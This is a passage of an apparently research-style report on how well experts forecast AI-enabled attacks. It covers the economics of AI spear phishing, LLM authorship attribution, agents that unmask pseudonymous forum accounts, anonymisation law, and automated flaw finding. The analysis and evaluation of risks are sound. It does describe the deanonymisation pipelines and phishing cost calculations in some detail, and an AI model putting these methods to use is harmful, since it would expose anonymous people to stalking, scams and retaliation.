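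Conversation is the ability with the least evidence. Brundage and colleagues had expected chatbots to hold longer dialogues with victims, and in 2023 Hazell still described this as a future ability. By 2025 Heiding and Lermen wrote that models could build trust through days or weeks of believable conversation, but their trial sent each person only one to three emails and didn't test this. Chatbots could clearly hold a conversation by the end of 2022, but counting clicks on a first message doesn't measure how much more money or information a victim gives up after a long conversation.

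### Cents against minutes

Tailoring an email by hand takes from a few minutes to half an hour, depending on how much the writer hurries. In 2016 Computerworld estimated that writing one spear phishing email took five to ten minutes, while SNAP_R could generate thousands of tweets in seconds or minutes. In the German experiment, the human researcher was limited to seven minutes per target, five for research and two for writing. When Heiding and colleagues reproduced their tool's work by hand for four targets, they spent about 34 minutes on each, mostly on research.

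With AI, each phishing email cost a few cents at most. Hazell estimated in 2023 that 1,000 emails would cost $10, not counting the research, which Wikipedia's editors had already done. Heiding's tool cost about four cents per email in 2024, including research. In a study published in 2026, the German team's emails each cost less than three cents and took about 45 seconds of computing.

To price human labour, Heiding's team used the average hourly wage in the United States, $34.55, and in Russia, $5.47. Their 34 minutes of work would cost between $3.10 and $19.58. Seven minutes of hurried work at the Russian wage would cost 64 cents. Even in this case, the most favourable to the human, the AI email is about 20 times cheaper.

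Cost per click matters more than click rate. On the German figures, 100 AI-tailored emails cost $3 and bring 10 clicks, or 30 cents per click. A human paid the Russian wage gets 24 clicks, but the labour costs $64, or about $2.65 per click, nearly nine times as much.

An attacker's third option is to send everyone the same generic email, which costs almost nothing. Tailoring the emails brings in about six more clicks per 100 emails, at roughly 50 cents per additional click. Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful attack earns $136 and, lacking better data, used conversion rates from legitimate marketing. A click is then worth about $3.20 at their middle rate of 2.35% and about 82 cents at their lowest rate of 0.6%, so tailoring is worth the extra cost at both rates.

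These numbers are rough estimates. People who click on a scam may behave very differently from people who click on an advert, and the calculation leaves out the work of turning a click into money. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* also notes that a click alone is often not enough to compromise a computer.

Tailoring ordinary spam with AI would still cost more than it earned. The campaign that Herley analysed earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email, so tripling its clicks would not come close to covering three cents of tailoring. AI has made tailoring cheap enough to use on an employee whose account is worth a few dollars or more to a thief, but not yet on everybody with an email address.

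Heiding's team estimated that building the tool would also cost about $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time. Assuming Russian wages, an attacker would have to target 10,213 people before making a profit at the middle conversion rate, and 54,123 at the lowest. A casual criminal with a short list of victims therefore wouldn't profit unless someone else had already built the tool and would share it.

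### The first two dates

AI phishing was first demonstrated in 2016 for tailored tweets, in 2021 for tailored emails with a human editor, and in late 2024 for tailored emails without one. AI has not yet been shown to match a skilled person who tailors each email individually.

The dates when AI phishing became affordable are similarly spread out. SNAP_R cost little to run, but Hazell notes that building it took significant expertise. In 2021, GPT-3 cost only six cents per 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so the main expense was paying someone to edit the emails. Using AI to write the emails became affordable in 2023, and using it for the whole process, including research, became affordable in 2024. These dates apply to targets such as employees, whose accounts have some value, but not to recipients of bulk spam.

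### How good the forecasts were

By this measure the forecasters did rather well. The forecast by Brundage and colleagues ran until February 2023, and by then a model could draft a tailored email for a person to correct. The fully automated version came almost two years after that date, so their scenario was, strictly speaking, too early. Buchanan and colleagues had thought attackers would welcome a tool that removed only 80% of the work of writing, and the Singapore team presented a tool of that kind nine months later. Aksela and colleagues expected attackers to adopt the technique by December 2024. Experiments can't settle when attackers adopt a technique, but this one was ready just before then.

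The forecasters were also right that AI would change attacks on people before attacks on software. In late 2025, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter et al., 2025) still found large-scale AI-driven attacks on people, while most AI-driven attacks on software were research demonstrations.

Buchanan and colleagues' reasoning was less accurate than their predicted dates. They worried that an attacker would need a collection of a company's internal emails to imitate them. This was sensible in 2020, because Seymour and Tully had needed to assemble their own training data from past phishing attacks. The problem largely disappeared once attackers could use a general model already trained on other people's text, and none of the later experiments needed a company's internal emails.

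SNAP_R probably shouldn't have changed anyone's expectations about the other attacks much. It was a narrow program that relied on the peculiarities of Twitter, and it could not have read a stranger's biography or found a flaw in software. A forecaster who saw it in 2016 and predicted automated hacking by 2018 would have been wrong.

The Singapore trial deserved attention even though it had only 17 spear phishing targets. The team got a usable draft by giving written instructions to GPT-3, a general model that nobody had trained to phish. This suggested that other attacks made up mostly of reading and writing might soon take little effort too, without anyone having to build a special program for each. Research on individuals was the obvious candidate, since it was already part of phishing. By the end of 2021, there was a good case for moving the forecast dates for such attacks some years earlier.

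The case was weaker for attacks that tolerate few mistakes. If a phishing tool researches the wrong person, as Heiding's did 4% of the time, the attacker has wasted four cents. An exploit with one wrong instruction may fail, and someone who misidentifies an anonymous author has accused an innocent person. Because phishing tolerates mistakes, unreliable models could easily be useful for it, and their early success there was weak evidence of how soon models would become reliable.

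## Identifying an author by writing style

An attacker who wants to unmask an anonymous writer cares about how many writers a method can name, but cares more about how often those names are correct.

### Counting small words

Stylometry works best with features that differ between writers but stay fairly constant across each writer's texts. The classic choice is function words, such as the "upon" that distinguished Hamilton from Madison, because writers need them whatever the subject. Punctuation and sentence structure are also useful. A program counts these features in known texts by each candidate to build a numerical profile of each one. It then counts the same features in the anonymous text and looks for the closest profile.

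A single feature of writing style reveals very little about who the author is. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave the example of how often someone prefers "since" to "because" in his blog post *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). That preference typically provides less than one bit of information, and one bit only halves the list of suspects. Picking one person out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, because halving 100,000 seventeen times leaves one name. A program therefore has to combine many features, and even more if some of them overlap.

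Until the late 1990s, researchers usually tested methods of identifying writers by style on whole books and two or three candidates, as Stamatatos (2009) noted in a survey. They also didn't control for topic, so a program could appear to identify a writer's style when it was only detecting differences in subject matter.

### 100,000 blogs

*On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) made stylometry look like a threat to ordinary internet users. The researchers collected 100,000 blogs and reduced each post to about 1,200 numbers, such as the frequency of uppercase words and the number of words that occurred only once. They left out words that revealed the topic. Then they removed about three posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and had a program rank all 100,000 blogs as possible sources.

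The program's first guess was right 20% of the time, while a random guess would be right once in 100,000 attempts. In 35% of cases, the correct blog was among its top 20 guesses, few enough for an investigator to check by hand.

The program became much more dangerous when the researchers let it abstain. Its precision rose from 20% to over 80%, while its recall only halved, to 10%. If applied to all 100,000 bloggers, it would have correctly identified 10,000 and misidentified at most 2,500.

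These tests compared posts with other posts from the same blog. But someone may well write about politics anonymously and about cooking under their own name. To imitate this, the researchers found about 2,000 pairs of blogs, each pair by the same person, and tried to pick out one blog's partner from the full 100,000. Accuracy fell to about 12%. When the program was allowed to abstain, just over 50% of the answers it gave were correct.

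In his post, Narayanan called these results "early lower bounds". Now that they had solved the problem of scale, he and his co-authors expected further improvements in accuracy to "come easier". They thought the gains would come from combining different algorithms and learning which parts of a person's style stay the same across contexts. He also wrote that the threat was "already real", although deliberately changing one's style seemed enough to defeat the program. Their forecast of easier progress can't be scored because it had no date or number.

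### More suspects and different subjects

Accuracy falls as candidates multiply because each additional person might happen to write like the real author. Suppose every wrong candidate has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of looking closer to the anonymous text than the real author does. With N candidates, the real author comes first with probability

0.999^(N − 1).

That gives a 99% chance of identifying the author among 10 candidates, 37% among 1,000 and practically zero among 100,000. Real results decline more slowly because some people's writing is more distinctive than others', and a blogger with unusual habits has few close matches however long the list is.

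A change of subject also makes an author harder to identify, because people's use of function words depends partly on what they're writing. A chatty recipe probably contains more uses of "you" than a political essay by the same person. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) measured the effect across blogs, tweets and Reddit comments. Standard methods were 83.5% accurate when the known and anonymous texts came from the same kind of source, and 34.3% accurate when they didn't.

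Researchers were still working on both problems in the years before ChatGPT. PAN, a long-running series of academic competitions in text analysis, used fan fiction for its 2019 contest, and the stories of known authorship were set in different fictional worlds from the disputed ones. According to PAN's *Cross-Domain Authorship Attribution 2019* (2019), some of the disputed stories were by none of the candidates. The 2021 contest covered some 278,000 writers. The 2022 and 2023 contests used texts by only 112 authors each, according to *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026). In all three of these later contests, entrants only had to decide whether the same person had written two given texts.

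Deciding whether two texts share an author is much easier than finding one author among many. In their own tests, Huang and colleagues found that a language model could do the former with an error rate of 7.6%, both for texts by the same author and for texts by different ones. At that error rate, an attacker who used the model to search the study's 21,808 candidate texts for one author would get about 1,650 false matches.

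The US intelligence community also considered the problem unsolved. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, its research agency, IARPA, called for proposals for the *Human Interpretable Attribution of Text using Underlying Structure (HIATUS) Program* (2022). One aim, according to the announcement reproduced in Price's *IARPA's HIATUS Program* (2022), was to represent each author "in stable fashion across diverse text types", the question that Narayanan's team had left open ten years earlier. Defense One (2022) reported that the programme's manager thought the work was "potentially game-changing", but IARPA probably wouldn't have funded the research if it could already do this.

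### Authors the model remembers

Language models made it possible to name an author without a list of candidates. Their training data includes a lot of writing by some people, along with those people's names, so the models in effect already contain profiles of them.

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished draft into Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.7, and it named her as the author. She described the experiment in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. The model also identified her from a school progress report and a college application essay that she had written 15 years earlier. It failed to identify friends who had published little, although for one of them it guessed two other members of the same private chat group.

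Others had mixed results when they tried this on their own writing. *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Opus 4.7 had sometimes recognised the post's author, but the next version, Opus 4.8, refused more often and never identified them. A commenter had one success and one failure with Opus 4.8. Anecdotes like these can't show whether a model is unable to identify an author or its developer has trained it to refuse.

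A much larger test followed in November. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text, without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples to compare. Their main collection was 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine learning conference. The conference had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments.

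The model's stated confidence helped indicate which of its answers were correct. On recently published texts, it gave at least 25% confidence for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. At that threshold, it identified about 22% of the authors with 87% precision. The 2012 program had identified 10% with just over 80% precision, and it had needed samples of every candidate's writing. The comparison is loose, because the new collection included some famous novelists and the old one was mostly ordinary bloggers.

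Fable 5.2 was much better at identifying people who were famous or had written a lot in public. It identified every story by authors with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but 4% of those by authors with no profile there. On Reddit, it identified who wrote 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, and 2% of comments by people who hadn't posted there. Desai and colleagues also asked the model beforehand to rate from 0 to 3 how well it knew each conference reviewer. It then identified 76% of the reviews by people it had rated 3 and none of those by people it had rated 0.

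The 55% figure for conference reviews is a poor estimate of the risk to an average person. Reviewers for a machine learning conference are mostly researchers who publish under their own names, and a review of a technical paper already narrows the candidates to a few thousand specialists.

However, when the researchers let Fable 5.2 reason for much longer, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% for Reddit users it had little knowledge of, and from zero to 8% for those it had no knowledge of.

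A model that knows nothing about how the candidates write does little better than guessing. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models a blog post and a list of possible authors, identified only by anonymous labels. The best model was right 43% of the time with three candidates and 8% with 15, compared with 33% and 7% by chance.

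Results improved when the models also received a sample of each candidate's writing. Habib and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Huang, Chen and Shu in which GPT-4, given such samples, scored 84% on a measure that combines precision and recall, while GPT-3.5 scored 31%. Better models are therefore better at comparing texts by unfamiliar authors, but they still need a known text by the right person, as stylometry always has.

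### How it is written and what it says

Stylometrists tried to remove topic because a program that relies on it can link two strangers who both write about sourdough, or fail to link one person's accounts if one is about sourdough and the other about tax law. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) did the opposite in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using content as their main evidence for linking accounts. An attacker only needs to identify the right person, whether or not the clues are stylistic. Some systems combine style and content. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes one that gives GPT-4.1 traditional measurements of vocabulary and grammar.

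This makes it hard to tell how much of the recent progress has to do with style, and the models' own explanations don't settle it. Piper found that the explanations were often "absolute nonsense" even when the model named the right author. Desai and colleagues checked factual claims in four models' explanations and found support for about 96% of them, but a claim about an author can be true without being what led the model to the name.

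In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) had models choose a paper's author from five names using only the title and abstract. The best model ranked the right person first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers. Random guessing would have scored 20%, so the humans were a weak standard and the model's nearly fourfold lead over them overstates its skill.

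The results also depended heavily on the other four names. When those people worked in unrelated fields, the model's shortlist contained the true author 84% of the time. When they were the closest available matches in topic, so that topic was no longer a clue, it contained the true author about 51% of the time. That was no better than chance, since the shortlist averaged 2.78 names, and choosing that many of the five at random would have included the true author 56% of the time.

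Desai's team tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 34 recent papers on language technology. It named one of the authors for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the whole text. Style doesn't account for all of the improvement from abstract to full text, because the full text also reveals the authors' methods and which earlier work they discuss. Citations can be especially revealing. Fable 5.2 identified 80% of journal reviewers who cited their own work in the review, and 17% of those who didn't.

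The best evidence that style helps identify authors comes from a test in which the same researchers had another model rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning. Accuracy on a set of private peer reviews fell from about 41% to 15%, so wording must have mattered a good deal, unless the rewriting also removed some of the content. For Opus 5.5, accuracy fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, but only from 35% to 31% on research papers. Disguising one's style seemed sufficient in 2012, but it is now a partial defence at best, because the content can still identify the author.

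### Whether style is now enough

Writing style alone still does not reliably identify an author. On AuthBench, which contains texts by 153,825 people in ten languages, the best model's first five guesses included a text by the right author only 26% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple method that counts short sequences of letters. The models could use content as well as style. But they were small and far weaker than Fable 5.2, and many of the texts were short, so the result probably understates what an attacker could do in late 2026.

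A fair test would repeat the 2012 experiment with a leading model and 100,000 people unfamiliar to it. The model would match their anonymous texts to samples of their writing on a different subject. Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that people who have published a lot under one name can no longer count on staying anonymous by leaving a text unsigned, and that those who have published little are still hard to identify from a single text.

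Narayanan's team was right that accuracy would improve, but the largest gain came from general models that had absorbed many people's published writing and could use any clue in a text. The work the team recommended, like IARPA's, looked for features of style that stay the same when the subject changes. A forecaster who followed only the stylometry literature in 2022 would have seen contests with 112 authors and an unsolved problem with changes of subject, and could reasonably have expected slow progress. That forecast would have been roughly right about identifying authors by style alone, but it would have badly underestimated how soon AI could identify anonymous authors by other clues.

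## Open-source research on people and the unmasking of pseudonymous accounts

Anonymous writers reveal their style and also facts about themselves, such as their town, their job or a child's age. Privacy researchers knew long before language models that it takes only a few such facts to single someone out.

### Three facts, or eight films

In the 1990s many American states gave out or sold hospital records without the patients' names, but often with their ZIP codes, birth dates and genders. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It listed the same three facts with each voter's name, so anyone could match names to hospital records. In 1997 she used this method to find the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of the state.

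The match works because there are far more combinations of ZIP code, gender and birth date than people. Cambridge had five ZIP codes, which with two genders and 100 years of birthdays makes 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of Americans probably had a combination nobody else shared. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* estimated 63% from the 2000 census.

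A unique combination of facts doesn't identify anyone until someone matches it to a list of names. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, described a later test on volunteers who had shared their DNA for research. About 579 of them had given all three facts, and Sweeney's team put names to 241, or 42%. Nearly all the names were right. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, replied in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* that such work did not discredit removing identifiers from data. It had a point, since a careful publisher can release less precise facts. Sweeney herself estimated that giving the county instead of the ZIP code would leave only 18% of Americans unique.

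Making facts vaguer does much less to protect people's identities when each record has dozens or hundreds of entries. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published 100 million film ratings by about 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed the names and told customers that they probably couldn't reliably find even their own ratings.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed how to find a person's record in an anonymized set of film ratings. Their program starts with a few films the attacker knows the person has rated and scores every record for how well it fits. Obscure films count for more because few other people have rated them. If the best score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores (a measure of how widely they vary), the program accepts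 the best record. Otherwise, it reports no match. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the eight were wrong and the rating dates were up to two weeks off.

For that result the researchers took the "known" ratings from the Netflix data itself. Their test with outside information used only a few dozen people's public ratings from the film site IMDb, and it found two of those people in the Netflix data. Both matches were extremely strong, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations, and one record suggested its owner's politics and religious views. But the researchers called this a proof of concept and said it did not indicate what share of IMDb users an attacker could find.

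### What protected forum users

Narayanan and Shmatikov expected their method to work on any large collection of similar records, such as shopping histories. Someone who complains on a forum that the tram was late again and the school had already locked its gates reveals something about their city and family, but not in a form that a program in 2008 could compare with a database. A person had to read the posts, decide which details mattered and look for someone who matched them.

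Pseudonymous users therefore stayed fairly safe for the same reason that most people never received a tailored phishing email. Anyone could in theory unmask these users, but it cost too much to do it to many of them, a protection that Lermen and colleagues call "practical obscurity." If an investigator needs three hours per account and earns the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, each attempt costs about $104, and few forum users are worth that to a criminal.

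There were exceptions, but they often depended on a mistake. Researchers were able to recover the internet addresses behind 66% of the posts on an anonymous forum for economists because the site had generated its usernames carelessly. The attack did not depend on what people had written, and better software could have prevented it.

### Guessing facts from ordinary comments

Before language models, programs that guessed facts about authors from their writing usually covered only age and gender, because researchers had few labelled texts to train them on. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues tried to infer eight attributes at once, including location, income, occupation and relationship status. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users, labelled the attributes by hand, and gave the comments to nine language models.

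GPT-4, the best of the models, got 85% of the attributes right on its first guess and 95% within three. It did best on gender (98%) and worst on income (62.5%). Many of the clues were small. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where these turns are common. The work cost about a hundredth as much as it would have with people and took 1/240 of the time. The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles, so at that ratio the model would need about 28 minutes.

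The researchers did not know the users and worked out the answers from the same comments the model read, so the 85% measures how often the model agreed with careful human readers. If a user joked about being ancient and both the researcher and the model took it literally, the model's answer counted as right. The researchers also picked forums where people were likely to mention personal details. The result is therefore good evidence that a model could replace a human reader, but weaker evidence about how often either was right.

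Even after a commercial tool had deleted every place, age, date, name and organisation it could detect, GPT-4 guessed 55% of locations correctly, down from 86%. Most privacy research on language models at the time dealt with what they had memorised in training, but models can also infer personal details from any text they are given.

A few guessed attributes are usually not enough to identify someone. Sweeney's 87% figure depends on exact dates of birth, whereas GPT-4 guessed ages. With ages in years, Cambridge's 365,000 possible combinations shrink to 1,000, so the average voter shares a combination with about 54 others. An attacker has to narrow that group using rarer details, such as an unusual job or hobby, and then search for the person. According to Lermen and colleagues, the developers of a profiling system called AutoProfiler still did this search by hand on LinkedIn in 2025.

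### From an account to a name

In February 2026 Lermen and colleagues published results for an AI agent that tried to identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts from start to finish. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they knew who each user was. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and web addresses. The agent then searched the web using the summary and either named a person or gave no name.

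It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on 86, for a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. The published counts leave one user unexplained. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Including failed attempts, each correct name cost between about $1.50 and $6, perhaps a twentieth or less of the investigator's $104.

The agent did less well on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics, with 5 wrong answers, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, with 1 wrong answer. The researchers think the second group was harder because much of what they wrote was generic talk about software engineering. The samples are small, so these results are only a rough guide.

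All these people had at some point revealed who they were. The test on interviews is more realistic in this respect. In December 2025 Anthropic published conversations with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with some details redacted to protect them. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 who had discussed their past research. It proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged 9 to be right after checking by hand, as they had no answer key. Another researcher, Tianshi Li, had already identified 6 of 24. Scientists are unusually easy to find, because a description of a project often leads to a published paper that names its author. Even so, the redaction had failed for some of them within about two months.

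### Matching accounts in bulk

An agent that searches the open web is hard to study, because nobody can tell how much of its success comes from the search engine. The researchers therefore built a second system, which matches people between two fixed collections of profiles. It follows the outline of the Netflix attack, with a language model doing much of the work at each of four stages:

- Extract: a model reads a person's posts and writes a short description of whatever might identify them, such as their profession, city or hobbies.
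- Search: software converts each description into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and finds the closest candidates.
- Reason: a model compares the closest candidates in detail and picks the most likely one.
- Calibrate: the system estimates how confident it should be in each match, and the attacker discards matches below a chosen level.

In the main test, the attacker knows somebody's name and wants to find their pseudonymous account, as a stalker or an employer might. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence level set so that 99% of the answers were right, a version of the Netflix method found one person (0.1%), while the full system found about 445 (45.1%).

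Most of the gain came from the third stage. With search alone, recall at 99% precision was only 4.4%. A list of numbers can show that two people are both programmers in Denver who like climbing, but ruling out a match requires noticing that one finished university in 2009 and the other was still applying in 2015.

The jump from 0.1% to 45.1% slightly exaggerates the progress, because the Netflix method was designed for long lists of film ratings and here had to work with 332 job-related attributes, such as programming languages and employers. The researchers also ran two tests on Reddit, splitting each user's comments into two artificial accounts and trying to match them again. One test split the comments by date, with a year's gap between the halves. The other split them by film forum, and both methods used only the films that people had discussed, which makes it the fairest comparison with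 the original attack.

| Test | Candidates | Netflix method, recall at 99% precision | Language models, recall at 99% precision | Language models, recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Reddit, before and after a gap | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |
| Reddit, different film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |

In the film experiment, language models beat the older method but still missed the great majority of users, because nearly half had mentioned only one film in both places. Among users who had mentioned at least ten of the same films in both places, recall at 90% precision was 48%. Identification therefore depends heavily on how much people post.

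Recall falls only gradually as the number of candidates grows. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell by about nine percentage points each time the pool grew tenfold. If that trend continued, the system would still find about 45% of people among a million candidates. That figure is extrapolated from a pool of 89,000, and the researchers call their similar estimate for Reddit coarse.

### People who are not trying to hide

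The bias in these tests is hard to avoid. To check an answer, researchers need people whose identity is already public, and somebody who links to their LinkedIn page evidently doesn't mind being found. The researchers deleted the link but left in other details, which may include years of references to an employer, a university and colleagues that a whistleblower would have avoided making. The split Reddit accounts have a similar flaw, since someone with a secret second account probably behaves differently on it.

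Lermen and colleagues accept that, for this reason, their recall figures are probably too high. They argue that the rate of false alarms should still carry over to other accounts, because a well-calibrated system that finds few clues should abstain more often rather than guess. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on people who were really hiding. Even if it is true, the system's answers would be less reliable in practice than in most of these tests, where every person had a match to find.

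An attacker who searches a whole forum will mostly look at people who are not in his other collection at all. The researchers give a formula for what this does to precision. Let π be the share of searched accounts that have a true match. Three rates describe the system:

- TPR, the true-match rate, is the share of matchable accounts for which it gives the right answer. This is the same as recall.
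- FMR, the false-match rate, is the share of matchable accounts for which it gives a wrong answer.
- FPIR, the false-positive rate, is the share of unmatchable accounts for which it gives any answer at all.

Then

Precision(π) = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR).

Suppose a system has a true-match rate of 0.45, a false-match rate of 0.005 and a false-positive rate of 0.002. If every account has a match, π is 1 and precision is 0.45 / 0.455, or about 99%. If someone instead searches a forum of 100,000 accounts for the 1,000 that belong to employees of a certain company, π is 0.01. The system correctly identifies 450 employees and gets 5 wrong, but it also attaches an employee's name to 0.2% of the other 99,000 accounts, which adds 198 mistakes. Precision is then 450 / 653, or about 69%. If only 100 of the accounts belonged to employees, precision would be about 18%.

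An attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. On the Reddit accounts split by date, the researchers report that an attack could still find at least 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 had a match. The test was too small to confirm that precision. Reaching it under those conditions requires falsely matching no more than about one unmatchable account in a million, and the test included only 5,000 such accounts. The researchers must have seen no false matches at that confidence level, but the true rate could easily be as high as 6 in 10,000, which would put precision below 2%.

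How much these errors matter depends on the attacker. A scammer can tolerate being wrong a third of the time, and perhaps a government that wants to frighten its critics can too. The harm would fall on the 203 people wrongly linked to an account in the example.

### A forecast inside the law

Whether European privacy law covers a set of data depends on an estimate of how hard it is to identify the people in it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people who are identified or identifiable, and leaves organisations free to use anonymous data as they like. Under Recital 26, which explains how to read the law, organisations have to consider all the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, taking into account the cost, the time required, the technology available and how technology is developing. A file can therefore be anonymous while it takes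 a week of skilled work to identify anyone in it, and become personal data once an agent can do it for $4.

The United Kingdom kept this wording after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published new anonymisation guidance in March 2025. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, organisations should treat a method of identifying people as more likely to be used as it becomes more feasible and cost-effective. They can ignore purely theoretical risks, but must keep their decisions under review as technology changes. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because of a data law passed in June 2025.

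The ICO recommends imagining a "motivated intruder". The law firm Boyes Turner summarises this intruder as someone who is reasonably competent, has resources such as the internet, and uses investigative techniques such as asking people who know the individual. That description fits the human investigator who used to spend hours on one account. The summary leaves out how many people the intruder could investigate, which is what AI agents have changed most.

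The EU's highest court limited this test in a 2016 case about internet addresses. It held that a method of identifying someone does not count if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or if the law prohibits it. A Council of the EU draft, written for a proposed package of changes to EU digital law, repeats both conditions. The first now applies to fewer datasets than it did. The second is odd from a security point of view, because a ban does not deter the people most likely to unmask someone for blackmail. British guidance partly addresses this by telling organisations to consider hackers and rogue employees.

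In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board adopted *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* for public consultation. The guidelines would replace a 2014 opinion, which the board says needs updating partly because of developments in AI. Organisations would have to judge how likely identification is for each party that might hold the data, since the same file can be anonymous to one party and not to another. The board cites a case about a press release, in which the court considered what investigative journalists could work out with better research skills than the average person. AI agents that are cheap to run narrow that difference in skill, so who holds the data may come to matter less.

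In a footnote, however, the EDPB adds that organisations which judged a dataset anonymous under the 2014 opinion need not assess it again, although it calls periodic reassessment good practice. A judgment based on the costs of identification in 2015 may therefore stand for years. Data that is already public can't be recalled if that judgment turns out to be wrong, so a sound assessment would have to predict the cost of identification over the time that copies are likely to exist.

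Forum users have to make the same prediction, usually without noticing. Staab and colleagues studied Reddit comments written between 2012 and early 2016. The commenters might reasonably have assumed that no stranger would bother to read everything they had posted, which was true for about a decade.

### Was two to five years right?

The Finnish study for Traficom was the only earlier forecast that gave dates for this kind of attack. Aksela and colleagues expected attackers to start using AI to mine open-source intelligence between December 2024 and December 2027.

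The research fits the Finnish forecast's window fairly well. GPT-4 could infer personal facts from comments by October 2023, more than a year before the window opened. In late 2024, just as it opened, the phishing tool that Heiding's team built could research a named person on the web for a few cents. Agents that could identify the person behind a pseudonymous account followed in early 2026. These dates show when the capabilities were demonstrated or became affordable, whereas the forecast was about when they would be adopted. The forecast may have been somewhat late if attackers were quietly profiling people with chatbots in 2023. It can't yet be judged too early, because the window stays open for another year.

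On the evidence so far, the predicted date was about right, but the reasoning was weaker. Aksela and colleagues thought it would take years before programs could tell which information mattered and attackers had a legitimate tool to repurpose. But a general language model could already identify revealing details well, because it had been trained on an enormous amount of writing by and about people. The legitimate tool was a chatbot, already available when the study appeared, and later a chatbot with web search.

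Experts misjudged the unmasking of pseudonymous accounts mainly by failing to ask when it would happen, so there are hardly any forecasts to assess. Sweeney, Narayanan and Shmatikov had shown that people were identifiable in principle, but they did not predict when it would become cheap to identify ordinary forum users from their posts.

Experts also had much less warning than with phishing. Eight years passed between the first program that wrote tailored tweets and a tool that could research and write tailored emails cheaply without human help. The first large tests of unmasking by AI agents already cost only a few dollars per person, because the researchers used commercial models that anybody could rent.

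## Finding vulnerabilities in software

Experts had much more warning that AI could find software flaws than that it could unmask forum users. In 2016, DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a public contest for programs that find flaws automatically. Brundage's team and Musser and Garriott discussed the contest in their forecasts, as did the Finnish study.

### The machines of 2016

In this attack-and-defence contest, each system had to find, exploit and repair flaws in finished programs, according to *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017). The organisers supplied programs made for the contest rather than real software.

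The winner, Mayhem, combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which works out from a program's logic which inputs would lead to each part of it. Suppose a program crashes only when a four-byte number in the input has one exact value. A fuzzer guessing at random has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance with each attempt, while symbolic execution can calculate the value from the condition. But each yes-or-no decision in a program can double the number of paths through it, so 30 decisions can produce a billion paths. Mayhem's makers therefore designed it to pass promising inputs between the two methods. One of them wrote in a blog post quoted by Defense One (2016) that the fuzzer was "great at quickly finding shallow bugs" but failed on complex cases. Another team, Shellphish, found a flaw that people had long thought no machine could detect.

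Even so, Mayhem "fared poorly" against human experts, according to Brundage and colleagues. They still expected rapid progress in the coming years, especially from deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks.

### What experts thought would come next

One obvious improvement was to have a neural network learn which inputs had caused trouble and steer the fuzzer towards similar ones. Musser and Garriott described one such program, NeuFuzz, that found three times as many crash-causing inputs as a modified version of a leading fuzzer. Many different inputs can crash a program through the same flaw, so this doesn't mean that NeuFuzz found three times as many flaws.

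Musser and Garriott counted large language models among the four main kinds of recent breakthrough, but they mostly saw them as tools for clerical work. In their summary of how AI could help prevent attacks, they proposed using language processing to sort bug reports and rate the severity of known flaws, and neural networks attached to fuzzers to find new ones.

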